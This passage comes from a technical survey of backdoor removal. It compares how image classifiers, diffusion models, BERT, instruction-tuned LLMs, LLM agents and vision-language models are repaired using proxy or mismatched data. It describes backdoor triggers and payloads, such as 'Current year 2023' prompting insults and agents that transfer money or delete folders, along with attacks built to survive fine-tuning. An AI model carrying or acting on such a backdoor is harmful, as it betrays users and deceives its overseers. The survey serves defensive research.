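| WaNet | 98 / 99 | 94 / 5 | 26 / 34 | 81 / 16 | 94 / 5 |
| Blended | 98 / 100 | 96 / 8 | 47 / 51 | 82 / 48 | 92 / 22 |
| Input-aware | 94 / 100 | 97 / 2 | 81 / 10 | 89 / 11 | 91 / 10 |
| Smooth | 97 / 99.8 | 98 / 10 | 83 / 40 | 96 / 3 | 97 / 2 |
| Trojan watermark | 98 / 100 | 96 / 1 | 47 / 30 | 84 / 30 | 87 / 9 |
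| Mean of eight | 97.1 / 99.8 | 96.6 / 4.5 | 63.2 / 32.0 | 88.1 / 21.9 | 93.0 / 7.1 |

Repair with FRED's images worked as well as repair with the original images against WaNet, and came within a few points of it on average. FRED did worst against Blended, where ASR was still 22%. GMI left an ASR of 48% in the same test, so more stable images helped, but the remaining gap may mean that FRED's images are still less stable than real ones. On faces, Blended still had an ASR of 52% after repair with FRED's images and 44% after repair with clean original images, so part of that failure comes from I-BAU itself.

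The foreign images did badly partly because the researchers used the victim to label them. The victim must give every Chinese sign a German label, even when no German class fits, and some German classes received few images or none. I-BAU then trained the model on those labels. Generated images avoid this problem because the search covers every class equally.

The advantage also held when Chen and colleagues used the same kinds of proxy with another repair method, Neural Cleanse, on CIFAR-10. Foreign images left an ASR above 60% for five of six attacks, whereas FRED left at most 45.5%, close to the results with clean original images.

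Distillation can make much better use of foreign photographs than I-BAU does. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU averaged 81% accuracy and a 6% ASR across nine attacks with FRED images, but only 48% accuracy with foreign images. Pang and colleagues kept 91% accuracy by distilling on unlabelled Tiny ImageNet photographs, though their mean ASR was 15%. The comparison is rough because the attacks and victims differ, but it suggests that inversion may remove more of the backdoor while distillation preserves accuracy better, at least on CIFAR-10.

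### What the generator needs

The generator still has to learn from a public dataset. To see how much the choice matters, Chen and colleagues trained generators on four datasets and used each to repair a CIFAR-10 victim with an input-aware backdoor:

| Generator's training images | Distance from CIFAR-10 | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 324 | 87 | 1 |
| STL-10 | 3,486 | 85 | 5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4,068 | 89 | 2 |
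| Caltech-256 | 3,845 | 80 | 24 |

The distance is a statistical measure of how different two labelled datasets are. It predicted little here, since the most distant set gave the best accuracy. Caltech-256 did worst. The researchers suggest that its 30,609 images, the fewest of the four sets, were not enough to train the generator well.

If that is right, FRED needs only a small set of generated images for the repair, but a large public set to make them. A company with a few hundred photographs of street signs would need to find more photographs or a suitable pretrained generator.

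If the defender has a few clean images, FRED can also use them to guide its search, by adding a loss that pulls the victim's internal features for a generated image towards those for a clean image of the same class. For the Smooth attack on traffic signs, I-BAU with one clean image per class left an ASR of 100%. Adding 20 generated images per class reduced the ASR to 0%, with 98% accuracy. But FRED reached an ASR of 2% and 97% accuracy without any clean images, so most of the improvement came from the generated ones.

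### Pruning without any images

A defender could avoid the proxy altogether by looking for the backdoor in the weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the fact that a trigger makes a small change to the image and a large change to the output. Some channels must therefore amplify it. For a channel $F_k$,

$$\lVert F_k(x+\delta)-F_k(x)\rVert\ \le\ \Lambda_k\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

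where $\Lambda_k$, the channel's Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the channel can magnify any change to the image. The exact value is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the bound is the strength of the channel's own weights multiplied by the strengths of all earlier layers:

$$\Lambda_k^{(l)}\ \le\ \lVert w_k\rVert\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

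The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the method only has to compare the channels' own weights. It removes any channel whose strength is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, $u$ was 3 and a repair took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues reported that, across seven attacks, mean ASR fell from 98.72% to 2.81% and accuracy fell by 0.67 points.

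Later studies got much worse results with the same method. In GTSRB tests by Chen and colleagues, it left 75% accuracy and 85% ASR for Blended, and 1% accuracy and 99% ASR for WaNet. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues had reported 94.06% accuracy and 0.56% ASR for WaNet, but a rerun in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* gave 10.23% accuracy and 100% ASR.

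Chen and colleagues blame the size of the triggers. The first inequality shows why size could matter. If the trigger has to change a channel's response by 10, a trigger of size 1 needs a channel that magnifies changes at least tenfold. A trigger of size 10 can cause the same change through a channel that doesn't magnify changes, which would not stand out.

This explains how a backdoor can survive pruning, but not why accuracy collapsed. An accuracy of 10% with an ASR of 100% is what a CIFAR-10 model would have if it assigned every image to the target class. The pruning probably removed channels the model needed. Trigger size also can't explain every surviving backdoor. In the 2025 rerun on GTSRB, a BadNets patch still had an ASR of 92.98% after pruning, with accuracy at 93.74%.

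The threshold may be part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that values of 3 to 4 suited most networks, but that the best value for VGG-16, a common design, was about 9. Without images, a defender can't tune the threshold or notice a collapse to 10% accuracy, which even a small labelled proxy would reveal.

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) combines a pruned copy with the original victim to limit the damage, again without data. Combining them directly preserved accuracy but restored too much of the backdoor. It worked better to first align the weights of the two models' neurons, using a mathematical technique called optimal transport.

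### Can the search reproduce the trigger?

Model inversion carries the same risk as Guided Input Calibration. When it generates images for the target class, it could put the trigger into them, and repairing the model with those images would then strengthen the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues found that generated images can carry a backdoor in this way. One method they tested trains a generator from scratch to produce images on which the outputs of the victim and a new student differ most. A student that has not learned the backdoor will respond very differently from the victim to a triggered image, so training can push the generator towards the trigger. With this method, a BadNets backdoor passed to the student with an ASR of 96.9%. Another method made more realistic images, but a Trojan watermark still passed through them with an ASR of 99.0%.

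FRED's generator has already learned to generate clean images, and the search can't change the generator's weights. Chen and colleagues tested whether this keeps the trigger out of the generated images. They trained a detector to recognise triggered traffic signs, which made no mistakes on a separate test set. They then ran FRED on victims with several backdoors, generating 100 images per class, and the detector found no triggers in them.

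Next they tried to force the trigger to appear by adjusting each latent vector so that the generated image came as close as possible to a triggered copy of itself. The detector still found nothing. This is good evidence about triggers that cover the whole image but weaker evidence about small patches, because an image can match the triggered copy at almost every pixel without containing the patch.

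They also put triggered images into the generator's own training set. With 1% or 2% of the set poisoned, the detector found no triggers in the output, and with 50% it flagged only 2% of the images. The test used one faint trigger and didn't cover an attacker who publishes a manipulated generator or designs poisoned images for this kind of repair. Ma used GANs to help make poisoned distillation images, so a defender should consider where the generator comes from as well as what it learned.

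The most likely reason for the different results is FRED's fixed, pretrained generator, but neither study varied the generator alone. Hong and colleagues also trained new student models, while FRED used its images in a repair method that searches for triggers.

### The equilibrium argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a clean GAN should not draw triggers. They treat its training as a game with the payoff

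$$F(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{real}}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}[D(x)]$$

Training the discriminator raises this number, and training the generator lowers it. $P_{\text{real}}$ is the distribution of the public images, and $P_G$ is the distribution of the generated images. At equilibrium, neither network can improve its result by changing alone.

Suppose the generator matches the public images except that a share $q$ of its output contains triggers. If the discriminator gives those images low scores, the generator can improve by replacing them with clean ones. If it gives them high scores, the discriminator can improve by lowering the scores. Either the generator or the discriminator can therefore always gain at least about $q/2$, so this state is not an equilibrium.

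The proof requires triggered images to be at a distance of at least 1 from clean ones, which excludes some faint triggers. For example, a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.01 moves the image a distance of only 0.55.

To rule out even one triggered image, the proof must show that one such image implies a positive share $q$. It assumes that the generator is smooth, so that a change in the latent vector changes the image by at most $K$ times as much. It also assumes that latent vectors longer than $B$ produce only meaningless pictures. Nearby latent vectors then produce similar triggered images, which gives

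$$q\ \ge\ \left(\frac{1}{K\sqrt2}\right)^{p}\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of entries in the latent vector, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This lower bound is positive, but with $p=100$, $K=1$ and $B=10$ it is less than $10^{-101}$. The theorem would then exclude triggered images only if training came within about that distance of a perfect equilibrium, and no real training run is that exact. The argument gives a reason to expect few triggered images from a well-trained generator, but the detector tests are stronger evidence that FRED's images are clean.

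### When the victim can generate its own proxy

Making proxy images for a classifier requires a separate generator, but some victims are themselves generators. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) repairs diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. An attacker can train such a model to produce a chosen picture whenever the starting noise contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model still produces normal images, so the defender can use it to generate clean proxy images.

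The method first searches for a trigger $\tau$, a pattern whose effect carries through the model's first denoising step. It then trains the model $M_\theta$ against a frozen copy of the victim, $M_f$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-M_f(\epsilon)\rVert+\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon)-M_f(\epsilon)\rVert\big]+L_{dm}(\theta)$$

The first term makes the model treat triggered noise like ordinary noise $\epsilon$. The second keeps its response to ordinary noise unchanged. $L_{dm}$ is the usual training loss of a diffusion model and the only term that needs images. Without $L_{dm}$, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but the search could find another pattern that still produced the attacker's picture.

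An and colleagues computed $L_{dm}$ either with 10% of the real training data or with the same number of images generated by the victim. The ASR fell equally fast with both, and image quality changed similarly. They show this for three combinations of trigger and target picture, all from the same attack.

This repair depends less on the proxy images than most repairs do. Fine-tuning on 10% of the real data alone left the ASR near 100%, so the terms that use $\tau$ are responsible for most of the backdoor's removal. The result therefore doesn't show that synthetic images could replace real ones in a repair that relies on the images alone.

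### Newer methods that work on the inputs

Some newer defences work without training data and act while the model is in use. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) proposes one that uses a vision-language model and keeps adapting as new inputs arrive. It also describes BDMAE and ZIP, two 2023 methods that use pretrained generative models to remove trigger patterns from each image, and REFINE, a 2025 method that learns changes to the input that neutralise the backdoor. It also lists work from 2024 and 2026 that repairs the model itself, compressing the network to break the link between trigger and target.

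Cleaning the inputs avoids the risk of damaging the victim's weights but leaves the backdoor in the weights. The company with the traffic-sign classifier would have to clean every frame from its cameras, and anyone who copied the classifier without the cleaning step would also copy a working backdoor.

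## Experiments that retrain language models on text from another domain or task

A defender repairing a language model rarely needs to generate a proxy dataset, because general text and instruction-and-answer datasets are free to download. Matching the victim model's task is harder, because a language model can write any answer at any length, whereas an image classifier picks one class from a fixed list. The proxy's task therefore usually differs from the victim's. For example, if a company trained a customer-service model on its own private conversations, no public dataset will contain the same answers.

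For language models, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered requests that produce the attacker's phrase or action. Open-ended answers have no single correct label, so researchers often replace clean accuracy with "utility", the model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

Most language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict words in a large body of text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task. A backdoor can enter at either stage, and a defender can attempt a repair after either one.

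### Repairing a model before it has a task

*Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where a model hub wants to clean a pretrained model before anyone downloads it. The hub doesn't know what users will do with the model, so it has no data for their tasks.

The main model attacked was BERT, an early general-purpose language model that turns a text into a vector. In the NeuBA attack, the attacker trains BERT to produce one fixed vector for any text that contains a rare symbol such as "≈". When a user later trains a classifier on top of BERT, the classifier assigns every text with the symbol to the same class. The POR attack does the same with odd strings such as "cf". BadPre instead trains the model to predict random words whenever a trigger is present, which spoils the vector.

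The repair continues BERT's pretraining on plain text and adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$L=\sum_{i\in A}\lVert W_i\rVert+L_{PT}$$

$W_i$ are the weights of layer $i$, and $A$ is the set of layers the defender wants to shrink. For BERT, this set contained one large layer from each of its 12 blocks, and all other weights stayed fixed. $L_{PT}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts hidden words in a text and needs no labels.

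The penalty pulls every weight in these layers towards zero, and the pretraining loss counteracts this for weights that help predict words. In the toy model with three weights, the penalty would steadily shrink the trigger weight, because the clean loss doesn't depend on it.

Zhu and colleagues repaired each model, then fine-tuned it on three separate tasks: judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. The attacker can't choose in advance which class a trigger will produce. The researchers therefore took the class that each trigger produced most often and recorded the ASR of the most successful trigger. The table gives ACC / ASR in per cent, averaged here over the three tasks:

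| Attack | No repair | 20,000 texts from books | 1,000 texts from books | 20,000 texts from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 92.9 / 99.1 | 92.2 / 10.8 | 92.1 / 12.7 | 92.4 / 10.1 |
| BadPre | 92.8 / 99.1 | 91.7 / 7.8 | 91.9 / 12.3 | 92.0 / 8.4 |
| NeuBA | 93.1 / 99.9 | 91.9 / 8.1 | 92.4 / 8.3 | 92.3 / 9.4 |

Some of the remaining attack success rate (ASR) comes from ordinary classification errors. The film review task has only two classes, so a clean model that misclassifies 10% of reviews would have an ASR of about 10%. The repaired models had an ASR of 12% to 15% on that task.

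The source of the text made little difference. The book texts came from BookCorpus, which was part of BERT's pretraining data, and the web pages came from WebText, which was not. Both are broad collections of English prose, though, so the comparison provides little evidence about proxies made of other kinds of text, such as computer code or legal contracts.

The amount of text mattered more once it became very small. For BadPre, the researchers measured accuracy and ASR on film reviews after repairs with between 5 and 500 texts:

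| Number of texts | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC after repair | 86.2 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| ASR after repair | 22.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 12.6 |

These accuracies are remarkably high for so little data, partly because each user trains the repaired model on labelled examples of the task before its accuracy is measured. This training can restore features that the repair damaged. A finished model gets no further training, so the same repair could lower its accuracy more.

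### What each part of the objective does

Zhu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the objective separately on the BadPre model. Continued pretraining alone left an ASR of 95.49% on film reviews, with 91.76% accuracy. The size penalty alone cut the ASR to 19.85% but lowered accuracy to 82.59%. Together they gave an ASR of 12.72% and an accuracy of 90.12%. These results agree with the linear theory.

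The balance between the two parts does not have to be exact. ASR on film reviews was 18.26% with the penalty at half its normal strength and 96.81% with it at a tenth. At one and a half times the normal strength, accuracy fell to 84.90%. With both parts in place, most of the backdoor disappeared during the first three passes through the text.

Pruning was less dependable. Removing the half of the neurons in BERT's 12 large layers that responded least to the proxy text lowered the ASR of POR to about 6% for hate speech and 7% for news. The ASR was still 63.60% for film reviews, so a hub that tested only the first two tasks would have released a backdoored model.

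Triggers made of common words were also harder to remove in one test. With phrases such as "at noon" and "last weekend" as triggers, the repaired model had an ASR of 7.22% for hate speech but 23.57% for film reviews. Such phrases occur in ordinary books, so the proxy may have helped preserve the model's response to them, as it did in the distillation studies with common-word triggers. Zhu and colleagues did not test this by removing the phrases from the proxy.

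### Repairing a chatbot with another instruction dataset

*Simulate and Eliminate* tested a later stage, where the victim already follows instructions. The researchers made four victims by fine-tuning pretrained Llama2 (7 billion weights) and Qwen1.5 (4 billion) separately on Stanford Alpaca and on 200,000 examples from OpenOrca. They poisoned 5% of the training examples so that the phrase "Current year 2023" in a request made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid".

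They repaired each backdoored model twice, once with 10,000 clean examples from its own fine-tuning set and once with 10,000 from the other dataset. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair with the model's own dataset, then after repair with the other. The last column shows the method the paper is named after.

| Victim | Ordinary fine-tuning | NAD | Simulated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
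| Llama2, Alpaca | 99.92 → 5.66 | 92.96 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Llama2, OpenOrca | 94.88 → 1.15 | 82.63 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 99.88 → 98.59 | 93.81 → 97.02 | 0.34 → 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 96.47 → 99.05 | 89.41 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.00 |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from any of the four victim models when it used their own data. With the other dataset, it removed most of the backdoor from both Llama2 models but still failed on both Qwen models. NAD, the older distillation method, also did much better with the other dataset on three of the four models.

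Wei and colleagues' explanation for images, that unfamiliar data moves the weights further, could apply here too. The in-domain examples in *Simulate and Eliminate* came from the data used to train the backdoored models, so the models had little left to learn from them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a new domain from the effect of new examples. Fresh Alpaca examples might have helped an Alpaca model just as much as OpenOrca did.

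The Qwen results show that training on unfamiliar data isn't enough to remove the backdoor. The researchers also used DPO, a standard method, to train all four victim models on public human preference data unrelated to either instruction dataset. The attack success rate never fell below 99.8%.

### What happened to utility

The researchers measured utility with three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science questions. This table gives the average of the three scores before repair and after repair with the other dataset:

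| Victim | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | NAD | Simulated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, Alpaca | 47.5 | 60.6 | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| Llama2, OpenOrca | 60.8 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 64.1 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 64.7 | 65.2 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

The researchers conclude that foreign data improved the first model and harmed the other three. This holds for NAD and the simulated trigger, but ordinary fine-tuning on foreign data clearly harmed only the Llama2 model trained on OpenOrca.

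The first model's 13-point gain under ordinary fine-tuning probably came from new learning, not from removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning it on OpenOrca raised its average to 60.6, close to the 60.8 of the Llama2 model trained on OpenOrca from the start. OpenOrca seems to prepare a model for these tests better than the original dataset does, so a defender can apparently gain from a mismatched proxy if it is the better dataset.

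With the simulated trigger, the other three models lost more when retrained on data from another domain or task than on their own data. The Llama2 model trained on OpenOrca lost 6.6 points instead of 3.8, one Qwen model lost 2.3 instead of 2.0, and the other Qwen model lost 3.8 instead of 1.6.

These tests don't show whether a model can still do the task it was built for. A customer-service model could keep its MMLU score but no longer state the company's refund policy correctly, or it could start answering in the style of the proxy dataset. For a model with a narrow purpose, the defender would need test questions drawn from its intended task.

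### The simulated trigger

The method assumes that someone has seen the backdoor at work and knows at least the first part of the attacker's response, but not what set it off. It has two steps:

1. Put a string of adjustable vectors $p$ in front of ordinary instructions $x_i$ from the proxy. Keep the victim's weights fixed and adjust $p$ until the victim produces the attacker's response $r_t$.
2. Keep $p$ fixed and train the victim to give the proxy's normal answer $y_i$ even when $p$ is present.

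The two losses are

$$L_1(p)=-\sum_i\log\Pr(r_t\mid p,x_i),\qquad L_2(\theta)=-\sum_i\log\Pr\nolimits_\theta(y_i\mid p,x_i)$$

where $\theta$ are the victim's weights. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words. They only have to affect the model in the way that the trigger does, so that training against them also weakens the response to the real trigger. The process resembles adversarial unlearning for images, except that the defender knows the output to search for.

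The first step should depend little on the proxy's domain, because the proxy supplies only the instructions that follow $p$, while the defender supplies the response. Consistent with this, the ASR was at most 0.34% with in-domain data and 0.05% with the other dataset. The researchers also planted four more pairs of trigger and insult in Qwen1.5 models trained on Alpaca and repaired the models with OpenOrca. Afterwards, three had an ASR of zero and the fourth had 1.31%.

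The second step depends much more on the domain, because the proxy's answers become training targets. When the defender knew the real trigger, the Llama2 model trained on OpenOrca still lost 6.4 points of utility, almost the same as the 6.6 it lost with the simulated trigger, so the Alpaca data probably caused most of the loss. The Qwen models lost 1.1 points or less with the real trigger, so the simulated trigger caused more of their loss.

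The method makes the strong assumption that the defender knows the malicious response. The researchers argue that this response must be noticeable or the backdoor would be pointless, and their method still worked when they gave it only the first token of the insult. But an attacker who wants a coding assistant to insert a subtle security flaw would want the response to look normal. Such a response might also begin differently each time, leaving the defender without a fixed $r_t$. The researchers tested a backdoor that chose among several insults and removed it completely from two Qwen models, but all of those responses were obvious.

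### Backdoors that survive unrelated training

The BERT experiments give evidence against relying on further training to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning the unrepaired models for three passes over clean examples of a new task left at least one trigger with an ASR above 97% in every case. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, likewise found that a backdoor can survive later fine-tuning on data very different from the data used to plant it.

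The most detailed evidence concerns agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out tasks. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The triggers were a user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. Each trigger led the agent to do something harmful, such as deleting a folder, changing a password or transferring money.

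The defender in this study knows neither the trigger nor the action. The defender plants a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, then trains the model to ignore the second trigger, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too. Half of the data for the second backdoor consisted of ordinary tasks without a trigger. Planting it worked in 100 of 115 attempts, and the original backdoor then fared as follows:

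| Effect on the original backdoor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| The agent still announced the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. Huang and colleagues call this rerouting. A test for the original action alone would have counted all 75 cases in the first two rows as successful repairs.

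Retraining always erased the original backdoor when the new one used the same type of trigger, such as another language. It also erased the original in many, but not all, of the pairs with different types. The kind of task in the new data had no clear effect. Training on banking tasks was about as likely to remove a backdoor from an office assistant as training on office tasks. Retraining all the weights rather than only a small added set also made no clear difference.

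A backdoor's survival also depended on the examples used to plant it. Huang and colleagues used another language model to write the examples of harmful behaviour. They took five backdoors that had survived with ASRs of 54% to 77% and planted them again with examples from a different model. Both versions of each backdoor started with an ASR of 100%, but the same later training erased four of the five new ones. The test was small, but it suggests that backdoors with the same ASR before a repair can differ greatly in how well they survive it.

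Planting several backdoors together made them more durable. In models with two to four backdoors, later training with a new one erased only 28 of 78, or 36%.

The final stage, training the model to ignore the second trigger, removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. When the model was trained simply to complete the user's task, the original trigger's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. These figures overstate that stage's effect, because the previous stage had already weakened many of the backdoors in the sample. One repaired model also still had traces of the old trigger in its intermediate layers, although the agent behaved normally.

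Planting the original backdoor took four passes through the data, and each later stage took two. The backdoor was not measured between passes, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly retraining affects it.

It also doesn't test a backdoored agent retrained only on harmless examples, which would be the most useful comparison for a defender with a proxy dataset. Huang and colleagues retrained a clean agent that way to see how it affected utility, and their results suggest that the examples need to be varied. They repeated eight everyday tasks with different cities and internet addresses until they had 1,000 examples. The agent then failed every test in that area because it never finished its reasoning section, so the software didn't detect its tool calls. With a similar set of office tasks, its success rate fell from 68% to 50%.

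### What could explain the disagreement

The studies' results may differ partly because of how far the new data moved the weights. The Llama2 repairs succeeded with unfamiliar instructions and failed with instructions the model had already learned. But distance can't be the whole explanation, since BERT's backdoors survived fine-tuning on a new task, which was also unfamiliar. None of these studies reports how far the weights moved in each repair, so the explanation remains untested for text.

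The effect of retraining probably also depends on whether the new data exercises the inputs or outputs that the backdoor uses. The backdoor in *Simulate and Eliminate* changes the opening words of an answer, and every example in an instruction dataset from another domain trains the model to open with something else. Film reviews seldom contain "≈", so training a classifier on them gives BERT little practice in responding to that symbol. The agent results fit this idea, because new data with the same type of trigger always displaced the original action. A proxy dataset with a different subject but the same form of input and output may therefore remove more of a backdoor than one that exercises another part of the model.

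The original backdoors also differed in strength. The Llama2 and Qwen victims had nearly the same ASR before repair, but the researchers planted Llama2's backdoor with a learning rate a quarter of Qwen's. That may have made it easier to remove, although the two models differ in many other ways. Attackers can also prepare for later training. Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that aligns the poisoned updates with the updates for clean tasks, so that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't work against the backdoor.

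The most direct test would be to plant one backdoor in one model and fine-tune copies of it on several harmless datasets, using the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The datasets should include new examples from the victim's domain, to separate the effect of new examples from that of a new domain. Measuring the attack success rate and the change in the weights during fine-tuning would show whether removing a surviving backdoor would take more training or different data.

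## Experiments that use the proxy to build a clean reference model

The repairs described so far usually trained the repaired model on the proxy, so a mismatched proxy could pull that model towards the wrong task. Some newer methods instead use the proxy to train or select a second model as a reference. The defender then repairs the victim by comparing the two models' weights or combining them. The victim's own weights can still hold most of its knowledge of the task.

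### Finding the backdoor in the weight update

OrthoPurify (Yang et al.) repairs models fine-tuned from public weights. Subtracting the public weights from the backdoored model's weights gives the weight update, which contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including the backdoor. Fine-tuning the same public weights on clean data should produce much the same update without the backdoor.

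To test this, the researchers fine-tuned clean and backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, and compared the five strongest directions in each update. For all six attacks, most directions in the backdoored update were within 30 degrees of the clean update, but one was more than 70 degrees away.

A real defender has no clean version for comparison, so OrthoPurify builds a rough one from the proxy. For each weight matrix in the fine-tuned module, the method works as follows:

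1. Subtract the public weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ from the victim's weights $W_{bd}$ to get the victim's update, $\Delta W_{bd}$.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the public weights on a few clean samples for 2 to 16 steps, and subtract the public weights again to get the reference update, $\Delta W_{\text{ref}}$.
3. Find the $k$ strongest directions of each update, using the singular value decomposition $\Delta W=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions in the layer's input, and $\Sigma$ gives their strengths. Call the two sets $V_{bd}$ and $V_{\text{ref}}$.
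4. Measure the angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets.
5. Mark the victim's directions that are more than 50 degrees from the reference, and remove them from its update.

Steps 4 and 5 use these formulas:

$$V_{bd}^\top V_{\text{ref}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,Q^\top$$

$$D=V_{bd}P_{:,I},\qquad I=\{i:\theta_i>50^\circ\},\qquad W_{\text{pur}}=W_{bd}-\Delta W_{bd}\,DD^\top$$

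The first formula uses $P$ and $Q$ to rotate the two sets of directions so that they match as closely as possible. A direction with a small angle is in both updates, while one with an angle near 90 degrees is only in the victim's. $D$ holds the marked directions, and $W_{\text{pur}}$ is the repaired matrix. The main experiments used ten directions, eight steps and 64 clean samples. One repair took 46 seconds on a single graphics card.

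### An example with two features

Take a layer with two input features, one for the ordinary content of a picture and one for the trigger. It has two outputs, one supporting the correct caption and the other supporting the attacker's phrase. Suppose the two updates are

$$\Delta W_{bd}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{ref}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.05\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The reference update is small because its training stopped after a few steps, but only its direction matters. With $k=1$, the victim's strongest direction is (0, 1), the trigger feature. The reference's strongest direction is about (0.97, 0.24). The angle between them is 76 degrees, so the method removes the victim's direction:

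$$\Delta W_{bd}-\Delta W_{bd}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For a triggered picture in which both features equal 1, the update used to add 1 to the correct caption and 3 to the attacker's phrase. It still adds 1 to the correct caption but now adds 0 to the attacker's phrase.

A less accurate reference can give exactly the same repair. If a mismatched proxy changed the first row of $\Delta W_{\text{ref}}$ to (0.2, 0.12), the angle would fall to 59 degrees, still above the threshold. The method would remove the same direction, because it takes that direction from the victim model. With a first row of (0.2, 0.2), the angle would be 45 degrees, below the threshold, and the whole backdoor would stay.

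The example compares only one direction, so it works only if the backdoor is the strongest direction. The full method compares ten, so it can also work on weaker backdoors. With $k=3$, several attacks kept a high ASR, presumably because some of the backdoor lay outside the three strongest directions.

### Results with matching data

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The models captioned photographs from COCO and answered questions from VQAv2, and the backdoors made them output "you have been hacked lol". After repair, ASR was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, attack and task, each measured on 512 images. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean samples left ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA's captions.

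The repaired models usually did their tasks about as well as before, and sometimes better. The largest loss was on question answering, where one LLaVA model's score fell from 70.18 to 61.39.

A control experiment on LLaVA's captions supports the idea that a few specific directions carry the backdoor. For BadNets, removing the three directions chosen by the method, which held 3.4% of the update's total squared size, cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.41% to zero. Removing the three directions closest to the reference took out 15.4% of the update but left an ASR of 83.79%. Removing three random directions left an average ASR of 70.7%, with large differences between runs.

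An angle above 50 degrees doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because OrthoPurify also found directions to remove in clean models. After the removal, three of the four clean models improved at least slightly, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.03 to 66.93.

### References built from other data

The researchers then replaced the 64 matching samples with three other kinds of data. They used LLaVA-1.5 models that captioned COCO photographs and had been backdoored with either BadNets or TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely captions match those written by people and can exceed 100.

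| Data for the reference model | ASR after repair, both attacks | BadNets: CIDEr before → after | TrojVLM: CIDEr before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs and captions (matching) | 0.0 | 121.48 → 125.85 | 107.66 → 130.08 |
| Flickr30k (other photographs) | 0.0 | 121.48 → 111.80 | 107.66 → 122.37 |
| COCO with shortened captions (other output style) | 0.0 | 121.48 → 112.03 | 107.66 → 121.21 |
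| VQAv2 (other task) | 0.0 | 121.48 → 119.29 | 107.66 → 108.63 |

The shortened captions averaged 4.3 words instead of 10.3, and most VQAv2 answers are one to three words long.

A reference model built from mismatched data removed the attacker's phrase every time, but caption quality was 7 to 21 points lower than with matching data. Caption scores for TrojVLM still rose above the victim model's because that attack had damaged its captions. The type of mismatch had no consistent effect. Question-answering data gave the best captions of the three mismatches for BadNets and the worst for TrojVLM, and two attacks are too few to rank them.

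The zeros are also less impressive than they look, because a defender can always remove a backdoor added during fine-tuning by discarding the fine-tuned module and restoring the public one. A repair is only worth doing if it keeps more of the victim's task knowledge than restoring the public module would. The mismatch table gives neither the caption score of the public module nor the share of the update that each repair removed, so it doesn't show how much of the victim's fine-tuning survived.

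### Why a reference from another task can work

Yang and colleagues argue that a few steps are enough because gradients computed on data from the same distribution point in consistent directions. They treat each step's gradient as an independent sample around an average gradient $\mu$. If $\Theta$ is the largest angle between the reference's $k$ strongest directions and those of $\mu$, then after $T$ steps

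$$\sin\Theta=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T\,\big(\sigma_k(\mu)-\sigma_{k+1}(\mu)\big)}\right)$$

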